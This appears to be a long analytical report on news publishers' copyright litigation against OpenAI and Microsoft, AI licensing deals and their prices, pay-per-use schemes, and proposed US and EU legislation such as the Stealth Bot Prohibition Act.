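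The publishers accuse OpenAI of deleting ChatGPT logs and have asked the court to punish it. If Stein agrees that evidence is missing, the low rates in the conversation figures will be less reliable. The publishers have put off asking for judgment against OpenAI over ChatGPT's answers until he rules on that request, and for now are pursuing this part of the case only against Microsoft.

### Retrieving articles

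Publishers have a better chance in court over retrieval than over training, because retrieval uses current articles for a purpose closer to the publishers' own. According to OpenAI's brief, when ChatGPT retrieves articles, Microsoft's Bing search engine first returns links and short snippets. ChatGPT then requests only some of the pages and picks out relevant excerpts for its answer.

OpenAI says this is a research tool that extracts facts and limits how many words it takes from any one source. It also says over 96% of the copies the publishers complain about were only snippets from Bing. That would make the claim much smaller, but it wouldn't excuse the remaining copies.

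The main dispute is whether losing a reader to a factual answer counts as harm. OpenAI says it doesn't, because the appeals court in the Google case thought that a snippet might lose an author a sale by supplying a historical fact, and that the author had no right to prevent this. If Stein reads the decision that way, publishers could prove a large loss of traffic and still lose on the fourth factor. They might reply that a snippet rarely replaces a history book, whereas a short account of this morning's vote can easily replace a news article about it. That difference is real, but to accept the argument, the court would have to treat news more generously than the rule against copyrighting facts normally allows.

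The publishers have useful evidence from inside the companies. Filings unsealed in September 2026 quote Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, writing that publishers face an "existential threat" from AI products that are "largely substitutive". Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, acknowledged in testimony that a chatbot can give people information without them visiting the source. Microsoft's lead lawyer had made the same point about the appeal of chatbots, describing them as "designed to answer your question", according to MLex's *News publishers move for judgment against Microsoft, OpenAI in US copyright case* (2026).

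Alan Chapell, who runs a privacy and technology consultancy, thought Turley's remark "likely eviscerates the fair use defense". Another lawyer called the documents damaging but not a complete game-changer, which seems closer to the truth. Turley was describing what people do with the product, but whether ChatGPT replaces the part of an article that copyright protects is a legal question. OpenAI will answer that people are replacing one source of facts with another.

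OpenAI also has evidence from an economist it hired, Avi Goldfarb, who looked at individual users and found that starting to use ChatGPT had no effect on their visits to the publishers' sites. OpenAI says the publishers criticised his work without producing a comparable analysis. The publishers reply that a company claiming fair use has to prove there was no harm. They also point to Microsoft's own records, which show people clicking less often in its Copilot chatbot than in ordinary Bing search. Those figures are redacted in the public version.

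As a fallback, OpenAI argues that publishers consented by not objecting. It announced its browsing bot in March 2023 and explained how to block it. Times employees were discussing the announcement by 1 April, but the paper didn't block the bot for nearly a year, and OpenAI says it had an implied licence until then. This argument could protect OpenAI for early copies, but it would be much harder to apply to publishers that had blocked the bot, particularly after December 2025, when OpenAI dropped its commitment that the bot would obey robots.txt.

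### The Times's lawsuits

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023. The Times says in its *Third Amended Complaint* (2026) that it had spent months trying to negotiate fair payment. OpenAI says that the talks were in good faith and that it learned of the lawsuit by reading the Times.

Other publishers joined the case, and the court combined their claims. These publishers include the owners of the New York Daily News and the Chicago Tribune, the digital publisher Ziff Davis, the Center for Investigative Reporting, and The Intercept. Together with the Times, they say the companies used 10.8 million works without permission, just over six million of which belong to the Times. OpenAI says the publishers' own experts found only 6.3 million of those works in its training data.

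Stein dismissed some claims in April 2025 but let the main copyright claims continue. A long fight over evidence followed, and in November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over the 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, lost, and complied.

In June 2026, after the Supreme Court had made it harder to hold one company responsible for infringement by others, the Times revised its complaint. World IP Review's *New York Times reframes OpenAI suit, sharpens focus on Microsoft* (2026) reported that the new version focused on what the defendants had done themselves. According to Sulzberger, the litigation had cost the Times over $20 million by that month. Euronews' *News outlets seek sanctions against OpenAI in copyright battle* (2026) put legal costs in the case above $28 million in July, though that figure may include costs other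 than the Times's.

On 9 July, the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI. The New York Times' *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs' Motion for Sanctions* (2026) said OpenAI had misrepresented its ability to search its training data. The publishers also accused OpenAI of hiding its search tools for two years, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. Steven Lieberman, a lawyer for the Daily News, accused the company of "hiding and destroying evidence", a charge also reported in *News outlets ask judge to sanction OpenAI in copyright case* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI has in turn accused the Times of deleting records of the newspaper's use of OpenAI's models.

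Stein dismissed more claims in August. The motions for summary judgment were filed in September, as was the filing about executives' fears for publishers, which The Information's *AI Executives Fret About Existential Threat AI Poses—to Publishers* reported on. In October, the publishers withdrew one of their key studies after OpenAI complained that the publishers' lawyers had not disclosed paying for it. They also filed their opposition to the companies' fair use arguments that month, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*.

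OpenAI's timeline still listed no ruling in late November, so after nearly three years the richest plaintiff in the industry still doesn't know whether it has a winning claim. Axios expected Stein to decide in the coming months whether all or part of the case should go to trial in 2027.

Damages may depend partly on what counts as a single work. US law allows a court to award between $750 and $30,000 for each registered work, and more if the infringement was wilful, without proof of how much the owner lost. The publishers want Stein to count each article as a work, rather than each issue of the newspaper. If the Times won on all six million of its articles, the minimum award would then be about $4.5 billion. A daily paper publishes about 35,000 issues over the period those articles cover, so counting by issue would reduce the minimum to around $26 million, not much more than the Times has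 already spent.

The Times also sued Perplexity in December 2025, accusing it of copying articles to answer users' questions and of attributing invented material to the paper. Perplexity's main product is an AI search engine, so this case tests retrieval more directly than the one against OpenAI. In 2026 USA Today Co. (formerly Gannett), the Seattle Times and Newsday filed their own suits. The last two are regional papers, so national publishers are no longer the only ones suing, but none of these cases has yet shown that suing is worthwhile.

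### The Justice Department takes OpenAI's side

The US Department of Justice filed its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) on 1 September 2026, three days before the motions. Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026) reports that this appeared to be the US government's first position in the lawsuits over AI training. The statement is advice that Stein can ignore.

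The department called training "extraordinarily transformative" and told Stein to judge it separately from the model's later output. In the department's view, a publisher can object when ChatGPT reproduces an article, but a few such answers should not make the whole training process illegal. In *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler thought this approach would considerably narrow publishers' claims over training.

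The separation helps publishers less than it may seem to. The department accepted that answers could infringe by reproducing protected text, but said that answers which merely compete with articles cause no harm under copyright law. It therefore rejected market dilution outright. It noted that the young Joan Didion typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked, and said that on Chhabria's reasoning she would have owed him money whenever she published. The example leaves out scale. Chhabria was worried about volumes like a million articles for $6,800, which Didion could not produce.

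The department also made two policy arguments. It said that if AI companies had to pay for training material, only the largest could afford to, and most of the money would go to big, established publishers. It also said that American companies would fall behind competitors in countries that don't consistently respect US copyright.

Matthew Sag, a law professor, broadly agreed with the legal reasoning. He compared training to earlier technologies, such as search engines and plagiarism detectors, that copied whole works without showing them to the public. He thought the department should have argued harder that licensing cannot cover the billions of works a leading model needs. Sag filed a brief supporting fair use in the case, so he is not neutral, but he has made this argument since long before ChatGPT.

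Mike Masnick, the editor of Techdirt, also agreed, despite what he called the department's lack of credibility. In *The DOJ's AI Fair Use Brief Is Correct* (2026), he warned that a ruling against training could endanger search engines, book scanning and research that depends on analysing large amounts of text. His main concern was competition. He argued that people who want to punish big AI companies would end up protecting them from smaller rivals that couldn't pay.

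That is the best policy argument against Sulzberger's position, and publishers should take it seriously. But it concerns the price and design of licences more than whether anyone should pay. A fee that rose with a company's revenue would not hurt a small developer the way a large flat fee would. The department also weakened its own case in a footnote, where it took no position on whether licensing was feasible. Fischer and Flynn (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Vivek Shah, the chief executive of Ziff Davis, called the government's argument muddled for this reason.

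Masnick called the argument about foreign competition "pretty weak". Coverage has mostly treated it as an argument about China, though the department mentioned only foreign adversaries and other countries' copyright standards. The department did not estimate what licences would cost or how much they would slow American companies down. National security is not one of the four fair use factors, although judges can consider public benefit under the fourth. Anthropic's settlement shows that one leading developer could afford $1.5 billion, but that was a single payment for past copying of books, and permission for everything a model needs would cost far more. The concern may be worth raising with Congress, but it gives Stein very little help in deciding whether copying a Times article was fair.

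The Times replied that the administration was siding with "a handful of trillion-dollar AI companies" against the creators those companies had stolen from. Graham James, a spokesman for the paper, said that both sides could thrive if the companies paid fairly, and that AI depends on the work people create, according to ABC News' *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case* (2026). Copyhype's *Will fair use undermine the open web* (2026) made a similar argument in legal terms, saying that if judges count the public benefits of AI, they should also count what the public loses when its sources of information weaken.

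The government is divided on market dilution. The Copyright Office had endorsed the theory in a 2025 report, but the Justice Department told Stein in a filing that this view did not "warrant deference". Albanese (2026) noted in *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* that President Trump had tried to fire the office's head, Shira Perlmutter, who is fighting her removal in court. Sources told Axios that the filing had surprised both the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office. Stein may therefore treat the filing more as the administration's policy than as the settled view of the government's copyright experts.

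### Suing without the Times's money

Sulzberger's figure works out to about $8 million a year. That is less than half a percent of what the Times spent on journalism in 2025, but it would pay for about 80 reporters at $100,000 each, more than many regional papers employ. The Times is also an awkward plaintiff for the industry because its subscriptions and revenue have grown since ChatGPT appeared, a point OpenAI has repeatedly made to the court. A struggling local paper might more plausibly claim harm, but it couldn't afford the economists needed to prove that AI was responsible.

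Smaller publishers have still been able to sue. Two non-profits, the Center for Investigative Reporting and The Intercept, are part of the combined case, where plaintiffs can share some of the work of obtaining evidence. Authors have gone further by suing as a class, with a few named plaintiffs representing everyone in the same position. The Authors Guild (2026) and its fellow plaintiffs asked Stein for summary judgment on the same day as the publishers. Anthropic's settlement also resolved a class action. It came to roughly $3,000 per book, including books by authors who could not have sued alone.

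That settlement covered only books registered with the US Copyright Office, and registration is the cheapest useful step a publisher can take. A publisher generally has to register an American work before suing over it in the United States. To claim fixed damages and legal fees, it usually must have registered the work before the infringement began or within three months of publication. Since 2024, the Copyright Office has let news sites register a month of updates in one application. Fixed damages are especially valuable to a small publisher because it doesn't have to prove how many readers it lost.

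Skipping registration puts publishers at a disadvantage, even though they can still sue without it under a law that forbids removing authors' names and copyright notices. Two small news sites, Raw Story and AlterNet, sued OpenAI under that law, but a judge dismissed the case in November 2024 because they hadn't shown any real harm.

Publishers should also put their objections on record. OpenAI's implied licence argument shows that an AI company may later present an unchanged robots.txt file as consent. Updating the file costs almost nothing, and if some bots ignore it, server logs can show which ones. Blocking may reduce traffic somewhat, as the Rutgers and Wharton researchers found, but OpenAI uses separate bots for training and search, so a publisher can block one and allow the other. An explicit refusal also matters in Europe, where American fair use does not apply and the law allows commercial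 companies to mine text unless the owner has opted out.

After that, most small publishers should probably wait for Stein's ruling before spending heavily on a case of their own. But US copyright claims generally expire three years after the owner discovered, or should have discovered, the infringement. This deadline is a bigger problem for claims about training that happened years ago than for claims about retrieval, which produces new copies every day. A publisher with good evidence that an AI product is reproducing its current articles, or getting past its paywall, has more reason to see a lawyer soon. A publisher that can complain only that its archive was probably in the training data has a weaker claim, and may do better to seek a licence or join with others than to sue alone.

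## When is it worth licensing journalism to an AI company?

A licensing deal is usually worth signing if it leaves the publisher better off than refusing would. Few deals will cover everything a publisher loses to AI products, and a publisher that holds out for full compensation may well get nothing.

Sulzberger advised publishers to "deal carefully" and judge a deal by three tests: long-term viability, fair value, and a meaningful say over how the AI company uses their work. He admitted that publishers would negotiate from a weak position, because AI companies "have already taken your content and intend to use it regardless". Fair value is especially hard to judge because most contracts are secret.

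### What a licence covers

Training rights often cover an archive that goes back decades. Once a company has trained a model on an article, the publisher has no practical way to withdraw it, so the deal is closer to a sale than a rental. Retrieval rights cover current articles, and the company has a reason to renew because it needs new ones every day. Display rights determine how much of an article the user sees, from a link and a short summary to a long excerpt. A publisher that depends on subscriptions should probably worry most about display, because a long excerpt can replace a visit to its site.

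Publishers have sold these rights in different combinations. According to Press Gazette, Le Monde lets Perplexity use its articles in answers, with links, but not for training. News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, sold Meta access to its archive and its new reporting.

AI licensing deals now focus less on training than they used to. Rob Kelly, who tracks the market for his own outlet, Media & the Machine, has logged 99 deals. He said in The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) that the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, while roughly 40 to 50% now emphasise it. The figures aren't directly comparable, because a deal can include training without emphasising it, but retrieval is clearly growing. That should help publishers that produce fresh reporting and hurt those with little to sell except an archive.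 Scott Purcell, co-founder of the Australian publisher Man of Many, made the same point in AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026). He said AI companies had already scraped the archives and would now pay mainly for content they couldn't already have scraped.

Contracts also vary in length. Brookings' *Can journalism survive AI?* (2024) put the norm at two years in March 2024, but Le Monde and News Corp both signed five-year deals with OpenAI that year. A short contract lets a publisher ask for more money if the courts rule that AI companies need permission, while a long one protects its income if they rule that the companies' copying was fair use.

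Some of the payment may not be money. Purcell described News Corp's deal with OpenAI as part cash and part credits for OpenAI's technology. Village Media, a Canadian local news company, got funding, credits and technical support from OpenAI, with no cash figure disclosed, according to Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), a tracker kept by a public relations firm. Credits are worth their face value only if the publisher would have bought the technology anyway.

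### What AI companies have paid

The table shows some of the deals whose terms have been reported. Most of the figures come from news reports citing unnamed sources, and the companies have confirmed few of them.

| Publisher and buyer | Signed | Reported payment | What the buyer gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News Corp and OpenAI | May 2024 | More than $250 million over five years | Articles from its US, UK and Australian titles |
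| News Corp and Meta | March 2026 | Up to $50 million a year for at least three years | Archive and new articles |
| New York Times and Amazon | May 2025 | $20 million to $25 million a year | Training, summaries and short excerpts |
| Financial Times and OpenAI | April 2024 | $5 million to $10 million a year | Archive and current reporting |
| Reach and Amazon | March 2026 | Depends on use, amount undisclosed | Content for the Nova model and Alexa's answers |

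These deals are a poor guide to the rest of the market. Only about one in five deals listed by Everything-PR has a dollar figure, and those tend to involve the largest publishers. Published figures can also differ. The Wall Street Journal valued Axel Springer's three-year deal with OpenAI at a minimum of $25 million to $30 million, while Everything-PR puts it at about $39 million.

Licensing income costs a publisher very little to earn, so it can matter to profits even when it looks small beside revenue. Kelly, who once ran a magazine company's licensing business, described it as close to pure profit. He thought News Corp's $50 million a year from OpenAI could exceed the profits of most of its individual publications. But the income is a gain only if the AI product doesn't take readers away, because the lost subscriptions would also have been highly profitable.

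Purcell warned that boards were treating News Corp's deal as the market rate. He said that an equivalent deal, scaled down to a mid-sized independent publisher, would be worth "low hundreds of thousands a year at best". He also calculated that his own archive at Man of Many would sell for about $25. It has more than 10,000 articles, and Bright Data, a company that sells scraped web data, lists news articles from $250 per 100,000.

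That is a price for copies of articles, without the publisher's permission or any promise of new work, so a licence should be worth considerably more. But if an AI company is willing to take the legal risk, a publisher's offer has to compete with scraped copies.

### The Times's deal with Amazon

The Times made its first deal with an AI company in May 2025, when it licensed its work to Amazon (Axios, *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon*, 2025). Amazon can train models on material from the newspaper, its cooking app and its sports site, The Athletic, and can show summaries and short excerpts in products such as the voice assistant Alexa.

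The Wall Street Journal later reported, in an article republished by To Vima, that Amazon pays the Times $20 million to $25 million a year in cash, nearly 1% of the Times's 2024 revenue. That is about $40 to $50 for each piece of work the Times published in 2025, before counting the archive. Each piece cost over $4,000 on average to produce. The Times doesn't need one buyer to cover that cost, since it also has subscribers and advertisers and evidently hopes to license the same work to other AI companies. But it would need a great many deals of this size to pay for the newsroom through licensing alone.

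In *New York Times chief* (Tobitt, 2026), Press Gazette noted that the Times had signed licensing deals "despite its strong stance". Amazon has permission to use the Times's work, and Sulzberger mentioned the paper's deals in the speech, so the implied charge of hypocrisy is weak. A stronger objection is that the Times tells other publishers to insist on fair value but keeps the price of its own work secret, even though they would find its contract more useful than its advice.

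Outsiders can't fully judge whether the Times's deal with Amazon meets Sulzberger's standards. Amazon can display only summaries and short excerpts, which gives the Times some control over how its work appears. But the Times also granted training rights, which are the hardest to take back. Neither company has disclosed how long the contract runs or whether Amazon has to stop using models trained on Times articles when the contract ends.

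Meredith Kopit Levien, the Times's chief executive, set out the company's terms at a conference in New York on 9 September 2026. AI companies "have to pay us," she said, according to *New York Times CEO Warns AI Companies* (Katz, 2026). Under any agreement, the Times would have to give its permission, control how the buyer uses its journalism, and receive an amount it considers fair and sustainable. These terms closely match Sulzberger's advice, and like him, she didn't name a price.

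She also said the Times was "prepared to enforce our rights where necessary". The threat is credible because the Times has already spent over $20 million on lawsuits, roughly what Amazon pays it in a year. Kelly pointed out that the Times also had some idea of what its work was worth before it sued, because of an earlier $100 million deal with Google. A regional publisher can demand the same terms but can't threaten litigation on that scale.

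Several other large publishers, including News Corp, CNN and USA Today Co., license their journalism to some AI companies while suing others. At least one lawsuit has led to a deal. The Brazilian newspaper Folha de S.Paulo sued OpenAI in August 2025 and signed a licence with it in May 2026. The terms are secret, so it's unclear whether suing got Folha a better price than negotiating alone would have.

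### Getting paid for each use

Under pay-per-use, a publisher doesn't have to persuade an AI company to buy its whole output. Cloudflare offered an early version called Pay Per Crawl, which charges for each page a bot fetches. It works as follows, according to Cloudflare's *Introducing Pay Per Crawl (private beta)* (2025) and SiliconANGLE (2025):

1. The publisher sets a flat price per request and chooses which bots have to pay. It can let a bot in free if, for example, the company already has a licence.
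2. A bot requests a page, and the bot and Cloudflare exchange the price through headers, the lines of technical information that accompany web requests.
3. If the bot accepts the price, Cloudflare delivers the page and confirms the charge.
4. The publisher manages its payments through Stripe, an online payments company.

Publishers can check how often bots fetch their pages, but fetches are a poor measure of value. Cloudflare's *Making AI search smarter* points out that a bot might fetch a page once and cite it in thousands of answers, or fetch it repeatedly and never use it. In July 2026, Cloudflare began moving to a system called Pay Per Use. According to Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026), the AI company reports when it uses a publisher's work, and Cloudflare bills the AI company and pays the publisher.

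One of the first partners, the search company Ceramic.ai, pays when an article appears in its results. It also tells publishers which queries led to the article, which snippet it showed and where the article ranked, according to PPC Land. That information could be valuable even if the payments are tiny, because a publisher negotiating a licence usually has little idea how much an AI company uses its work.

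The drawback is that publishers have to trust the buyer's count of uses. Southern (2026) described the scheme in *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta* as paying for "the AI uses that buyers report". A publisher can find a bot's visits in its own server logs, but it can't see which articles contributed to a private answer. Any pay-per-use contract should therefore let an independent auditor check the buyer's records.

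Publishers should also be careful about accepting the same price when a page is used in an answer as when it is fetched. In *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*, Pachal (2026) reports AirOps research that found only about 15% of the pages ChatGPT retrieves appear in its final answers. At that rate, a publisher would need to charge nearly seven times as much per use as per fetch to earn the same amount. Pachal argues that the other 85% also has value, since a page can shape an answer without appearing as a source.

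Going rates are very low. Exa, which crawls the web and sells what it finds to AI developers, charges $1 for the full text of 1,000 pages. At that price, a publisher would have to sell 100 million pages to earn $100,000. Jonathan Roberts, chief innovation officer of the magazine publisher People Inc, complained that such brokers "take content from the internet for free and sell it for money".

As long as AI companies can buy an article from a broker for a tenth of a cent, publishers will struggle to charge much more. This gives publishers a commercial reason to sue the sellers of scraped articles as well as the buyers. The Times and three other newspapers sued Brave Software on 2 November 2026, accusing it of scraping news and selling it to AI companies.

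Microsoft is building a marketplace that pays publishers when AI products use their work, with its own Copilot assistant as the first buyer. Perplexity set aside $42.5 million for publishers whose work its Comet browser uses (CJR, *Lawsuit or License?*, 2025). Yahoo became the first licensee of a collective licensing scheme in November 2026. The scheme's payments depend partly on how much of an article an AI product uses and whether it credits the publisher (Deck, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of "Spotify-like" collective AI content licensing model*, 2026). Cloudflare is testing a way to charge AI agents for individual pages or datasets in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value (Lohe, *Announcing the Monetization Gateway*, 2026).

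A generous revenue share doesn't guarantee much income. ProRata, an AI company that runs a search engine called Gist, promises publishers half its revenue and had signed up more than 500 publications by June 2025. As far as Kelly knew in September 2026, it hadn't paid them yet. Half of a small AI company's revenue may come to less than a large one would pay at a fraction of a cent per use. The reported prices so far support Sulzberger's doubts about micropayments.

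### How much money is reaching publishers

News publishers signed 146 deals with AI companies in the three years to June 2026, according to a tracker from the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. The tracker listed only 23 lawsuits (Suárez, 2026, *A. G. Sulzberger on why publishers should fight AI companies (and how)*). An earlier tracker, Brown's *Platforms and Publishers*, listed 100 confirmed deals by February 2025. If the two trackers used similar definitions, publishers and AI companies agreed to about three deals a month between those dates.

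Many publishers can neither license nor sue, and a single deal or lawsuit can involve hundreds of titles, so the count doesn't show that publishers prefer licensing to suing by six to one. More than 30 local publishers with about 400 titles joined one lawsuit in June 2026. Other trackers' totals also differ widely, depending on what they include.

Both numbers have risen since June. OpenAI signed deals with two Indian newspaper groups in September, at a reported $3 million and $5 million a year, and with two French groups in November. Google expanded a paid programme for AI features to more than 400 publications. MediaPost's *Google Pays News Publishers For Content, Expands AI Pilot* (2026) reported that Google acknowledged paying the publications for the use of their content.

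Sulzberger had said that even Anthropic was unwilling to pay for the journalism it used. In November, *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) covered a reported deal between Anthropic and the Associated Press for live election results. Neither company has confirmed it. The deal would mean Anthropic was buying from a news organisation, but election results are closer to a data service than to the reporting Sulzberger had in mind.

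Most publishers don't expect much money from AI companies. The Reuters Institute asked hundreds of media managers how much they expected to receive from them in three years' time. 20% expected a significant amount, 49% a minor sum, and 20% nothing. None thought it would be their main source of income. Sulzberger said that the "vast majority" expected no significant income, which is a little strong for the 69% who expected a minor sum or nothing.

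Sulzberger estimated that less than half of 1% of AI investment goes to the people and companies whose work the models use. American private investment in AI was nearly $350 billion in 2025, so half of 1% would be about $1.75 billion. That is less than The New York Times alone spent on journalism that year, and every news publisher would have to share it with authors, musicians and film studios.

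The deals with published prices suggest that Sulzberger's estimate was too high. The largest, including Google's payment of about $60 million a year to the discussion site Reddit, add up to a little over $200 million annually, or about 0.06% of the investment. Secret deals would have to be worth more than seven times as much for the total to reach half of 1%. Purcell cited another count, which found that AI companies had committed roughly $3 billion to publishers since 2023. Spread over three years, that would be about 0.3% of one year's investment.

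Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors alone equals more than 0.4% of the 2025 investment, so adding it to the licensing deals could push the total past half of 1%. But Sulzberger was talking about licensing, and a single payment for past copying doesn't provide regular income.

The percentage is better evidence of what AI companies can afford than of what they should pay. Investment goes mostly to things like chips and data centres, and it can rise or fall without any change in an article's value. A fair price would depend on how much an article improves an AI product and how many readers the publisher loses. Publishers know little about how much their articles improve AI products, and only somewhat more about how many readers they lose.

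### An invented example

A hypothetical regional publisher earns money from digital advertising and subscriptions. The figures here are all invented, though the fee is in the range Purcell thought realistic for a mid-sized publisher.

The site gets 60 million visits a year and earns $20 in advertising per 1,000 visits. It has 30,000 subscribers who each pay $100 a year. Google sends it 24 million of its visits, and AI answers reduce that traffic by a quarter, so it loses six million visits and $120,000 in advertising. It also signs up 600 fewer subscribers, who would have stayed for three years on average and paid $180,000 in total.

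A chatbot company offers a publisher $200,000 a year for the right to retrieve and summarise the publisher's articles. Legal and technical work would cost $30,000 a year. The publisher also expects to lose another $50,000 because the chatbot's licensed answers would be fuller than its current ones.

| Yearly effect | Refuse | Sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Licence fee | $0 | +$200,000 |
| Legal and technical costs | $0 | -$30,000 |
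| Advertising lost to AI answers | -$120,000 | -$120,000 |
| Subscriptions lost to AI answers | -$180,000 | -$180,000 |
| Extra loss from fuller answers | $0 | -$50,000 |
| Total | -$300,000 | -$180,000 |

Signing leaves the publisher $120,000 better off each year, so refusing the deal would be a mistake even though the fee doesn't cover its losses. Most of those losses come from Google's summaries, which will continue whether or not the publisher signs with the chatbot company.

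Whether licensing is worthwhile depends heavily on the extra loss, which is also the hardest figure to estimate. If the licensed answers led 1,700 existing subscribers to cancel, about one in 18, the publisher would lose everything it gained from the fee. A strict limit on excerpts could therefore be worth more than a larger payment.

If the extra loss doubled every year while the fee stayed the same, the deal would be costing the publisher money by the third year. This is a good reason to take Sulzberger's advice about long-term viability seriously. A right to leave early, or a fee that rises with use, would protect the publisher better than a forecast made at signing.

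### When the offer is small or never comes

Many publishers have no real offer to put in that table. Kelly said large publishers have lawyers and small ones mostly want people to discover them, while mid-sized publishers have neither advantage. Pachal reported that even the big deals seemed to be slowing by October 2026, and a publishing executive at a London event said talks with AI companies had nearly stopped. The French deals in November show that licensing deals are still being made, but they went to large groups. Branko Brkic, writing in The Nerve after the speech, wanted Sulzberger to offer a plan that thousands of struggling newsrooms could join.

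A small publisher can still opt into a pay-per-use scheme or a collective deal. In March, the News/Media Alliance, an American trade association, agreed terms with the AI company Bria that the Alliance's roughly 2,200 members can choose to accept. Bria splits the revenue equally with publishers according to how often its customers use their work. The Times itself has joined SPUR, which is developing common licensing standards (Tobitt, 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*). Such groups may eventually get small publishers better terms than they could negotiate alone.

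A publisher has good reason to accept a modest deal in the meantime. AI companies have probably scraped its archive already, so refusing doesn't keep its work out of their models. A few thousand dollars could pay for freelance reporting, and usage data would help the publisher negotiate later. Some publishers may get more from readers than from licensing fees. Yelp's deal with OpenAI puts a button in ChatGPT's answers that lets users request a quote from a business, and Kelly expects publishers to sell subscriptions in a similar way.

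The main argument against small deals is that they can set a low price for everyone. A publisher that sells its archive for a few thousand dollars gives AI companies a low price to cite in the next negotiation, and perhaps in court. That publisher keeps the whole fee even though the precedent mostly hurts other publishers. This gives publishers a reason to agree on minimum terms, but a struggling local paper can't be expected to turn down money to protect the bargaining position of a larger publisher such as News Corp.

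Publishers should also ask why the company wants the deal. The Audiencers' *Inside WAN-IFRA Marseille 2026* (2026) advised them to check whether a deal was a product partnership or a "defensive payout". A company paying mainly to avoid a lawsuit may not renew if a court rules in its favour. The publisher is more likely to keep the income if the company's product needs fresh local reporting every day.

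A small publisher risks little by accepting a low fee to let an AI company retrieve its articles for one year, provided the contract limits excerpts and allows the publisher to leave. It should be much more reluctant to grant permanent training rights or give up legal claims over past copying. Those concessions would outlast the payments, and what the publisher gave up could become much more valuable if the Times wins its copyright lawsuit.

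## What should publishers ask lawmakers for?

American publishers should concentrate on asking lawmakers to require bots to identify themselves and AI companies to report which articles their products use. Both requirements would help however the courts rule on fair use, and a bill on bots is already before the House and the Senate. Sulzberger also asked for stronger copyright and for legal responsibility when AI products defame people. But Congress has little reason to settle the copyright question while judges are still considering it, and a badly worded defamation law could hurt newspapers too.

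| Request | Law today | Main proposals | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stronger copyright | US judges apply fair use; EU law allows text mining unless the owner opts out | A US right to sue over training without consent; a revised EU directive | Neither is law |
| Bots that identify themselves | No general duty in US law | Stealth Bot Prohibition Act | Before both houses of Congress |
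| Disclosure of use | The EU and California require summaries of training data | US bills for a public register and for subpoenas | None has passed |
| Liability for defamation | Ordinary defamation law, with a possible shield for AI companies | Removing that shield | None has passed |

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any of the American bills that haven't passed by then.

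### Copyright

No US statute deals specifically with AI training, and AI companies have lobbied to keep their use of copyrighted work legal. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that letting models learn from copyrighted material was a matter of national security. Google asked for fair use and for exceptions covering text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. A broad exception written into law would help them more than a court victory, because a ruling depends partly on the evidence in one case and an exception could protect every developer, whatever harm a publisher could prove.

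Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed nearly the opposite in July 2025. Their bill would let people sue a company that used their copyrighted works or personal data for AI without first getting their express consent.

The White House took a position between the two in March 2026. It said it believed training on copyrighted material was lawful, but recommended that Congress leave the question to the courts. It also suggested that Congress consider letting copyright owners negotiate licences together without breaking antitrust law. Publishers should ask Congress for this, since the Justice Department's support for OpenAI makes it unlikely that this administration would back a ban on unlicensed training.

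Sulzberger asked lawmakers to make sure existing protections are "reinforced (not weakened)", which is too vague to put in a bill. It would be more useful to ask for a rule requiring AI companies to get permission before they retrieve and display recent news, whatever the courts decide about training. This rule would cover the articles that still earn publishers money.

The European Union already has something similar. Its 2019 Copyright Directive gives press publishers control over how online services use their articles for two years after publication. The right doesn't cover links, "very short extracts" or facts, so a chatbot that restates the news in its own words may fall outside it. Enforcing it also takes a determined regulator. France's competition authority fined Google €250 million in March 2024, partly because Google had used publishers' articles for its chatbot Bard without telling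 them.

The same directive contains Europe's opt-out rule on text mining. Legislators wrote it before ChatGPT existed, and copyright owners dispute whether it covers chatbots. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled that it didn't cover song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorised.

In March 2026, the European Parliament called for payment to copyright owners and fuller disclosure, but its resolution isn't binding. Only the European Commission can propose EU legislation, and it is still doing preparatory work on revising the copyright directive. A revision could take years. The Commission proposed the existing directive in September 2016, and member states had until June 2021 to write it into national law. On the same schedule, a proposal made in 2027 would take full effect around the end of 2031.

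### The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act

American publishers' main legislative campaign this year is against bots that scrape their sites. Representatives Laurel Lee and Gus Bilirakis, both Florida Republicans, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, H.R. 9915, on 23 July 2026. The News/Media Alliance wrote the bill, according to AdExchanger's *A New Bill Targets ‘Bad Bots’ That Scrape Websites Without Permission*.

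The U.S. House of Representatives' *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026) defines its terms very broadly. A bot is any software that accesses a website, including an AI agent acting for a user. A stealth bot is one that doesn't disclose its identity and purpose beforehand. It might send a false user-agent string, the text that identifies software to a website, or fail to disclose what the page will be used for, such as search indexing, training or retrieval.

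Using a stealth bot would not always be illegal. The bill has two prohibitions:

1. Nobody may use a stealth bot where this is reasonably likely to harm or "burden" a site's technical or commercial operation.
2. Nobody may intentionally disguise a bot as a human user for use in connection with generative AI. Here the government would not have to show any likely harm.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could seek a penalty of up to $53,000 for each violation, rising with inflation. The bill does not define a single violation. If every page request counted as a violation, a crawl of 1,000 pages could bring a penalty of up to $53 million. State attorneys general could also sue and seek damages for their residents, but publishers would get no new right to sue and would have to persuade a public official to take the case. The law would take effect 180 days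 after enactment.

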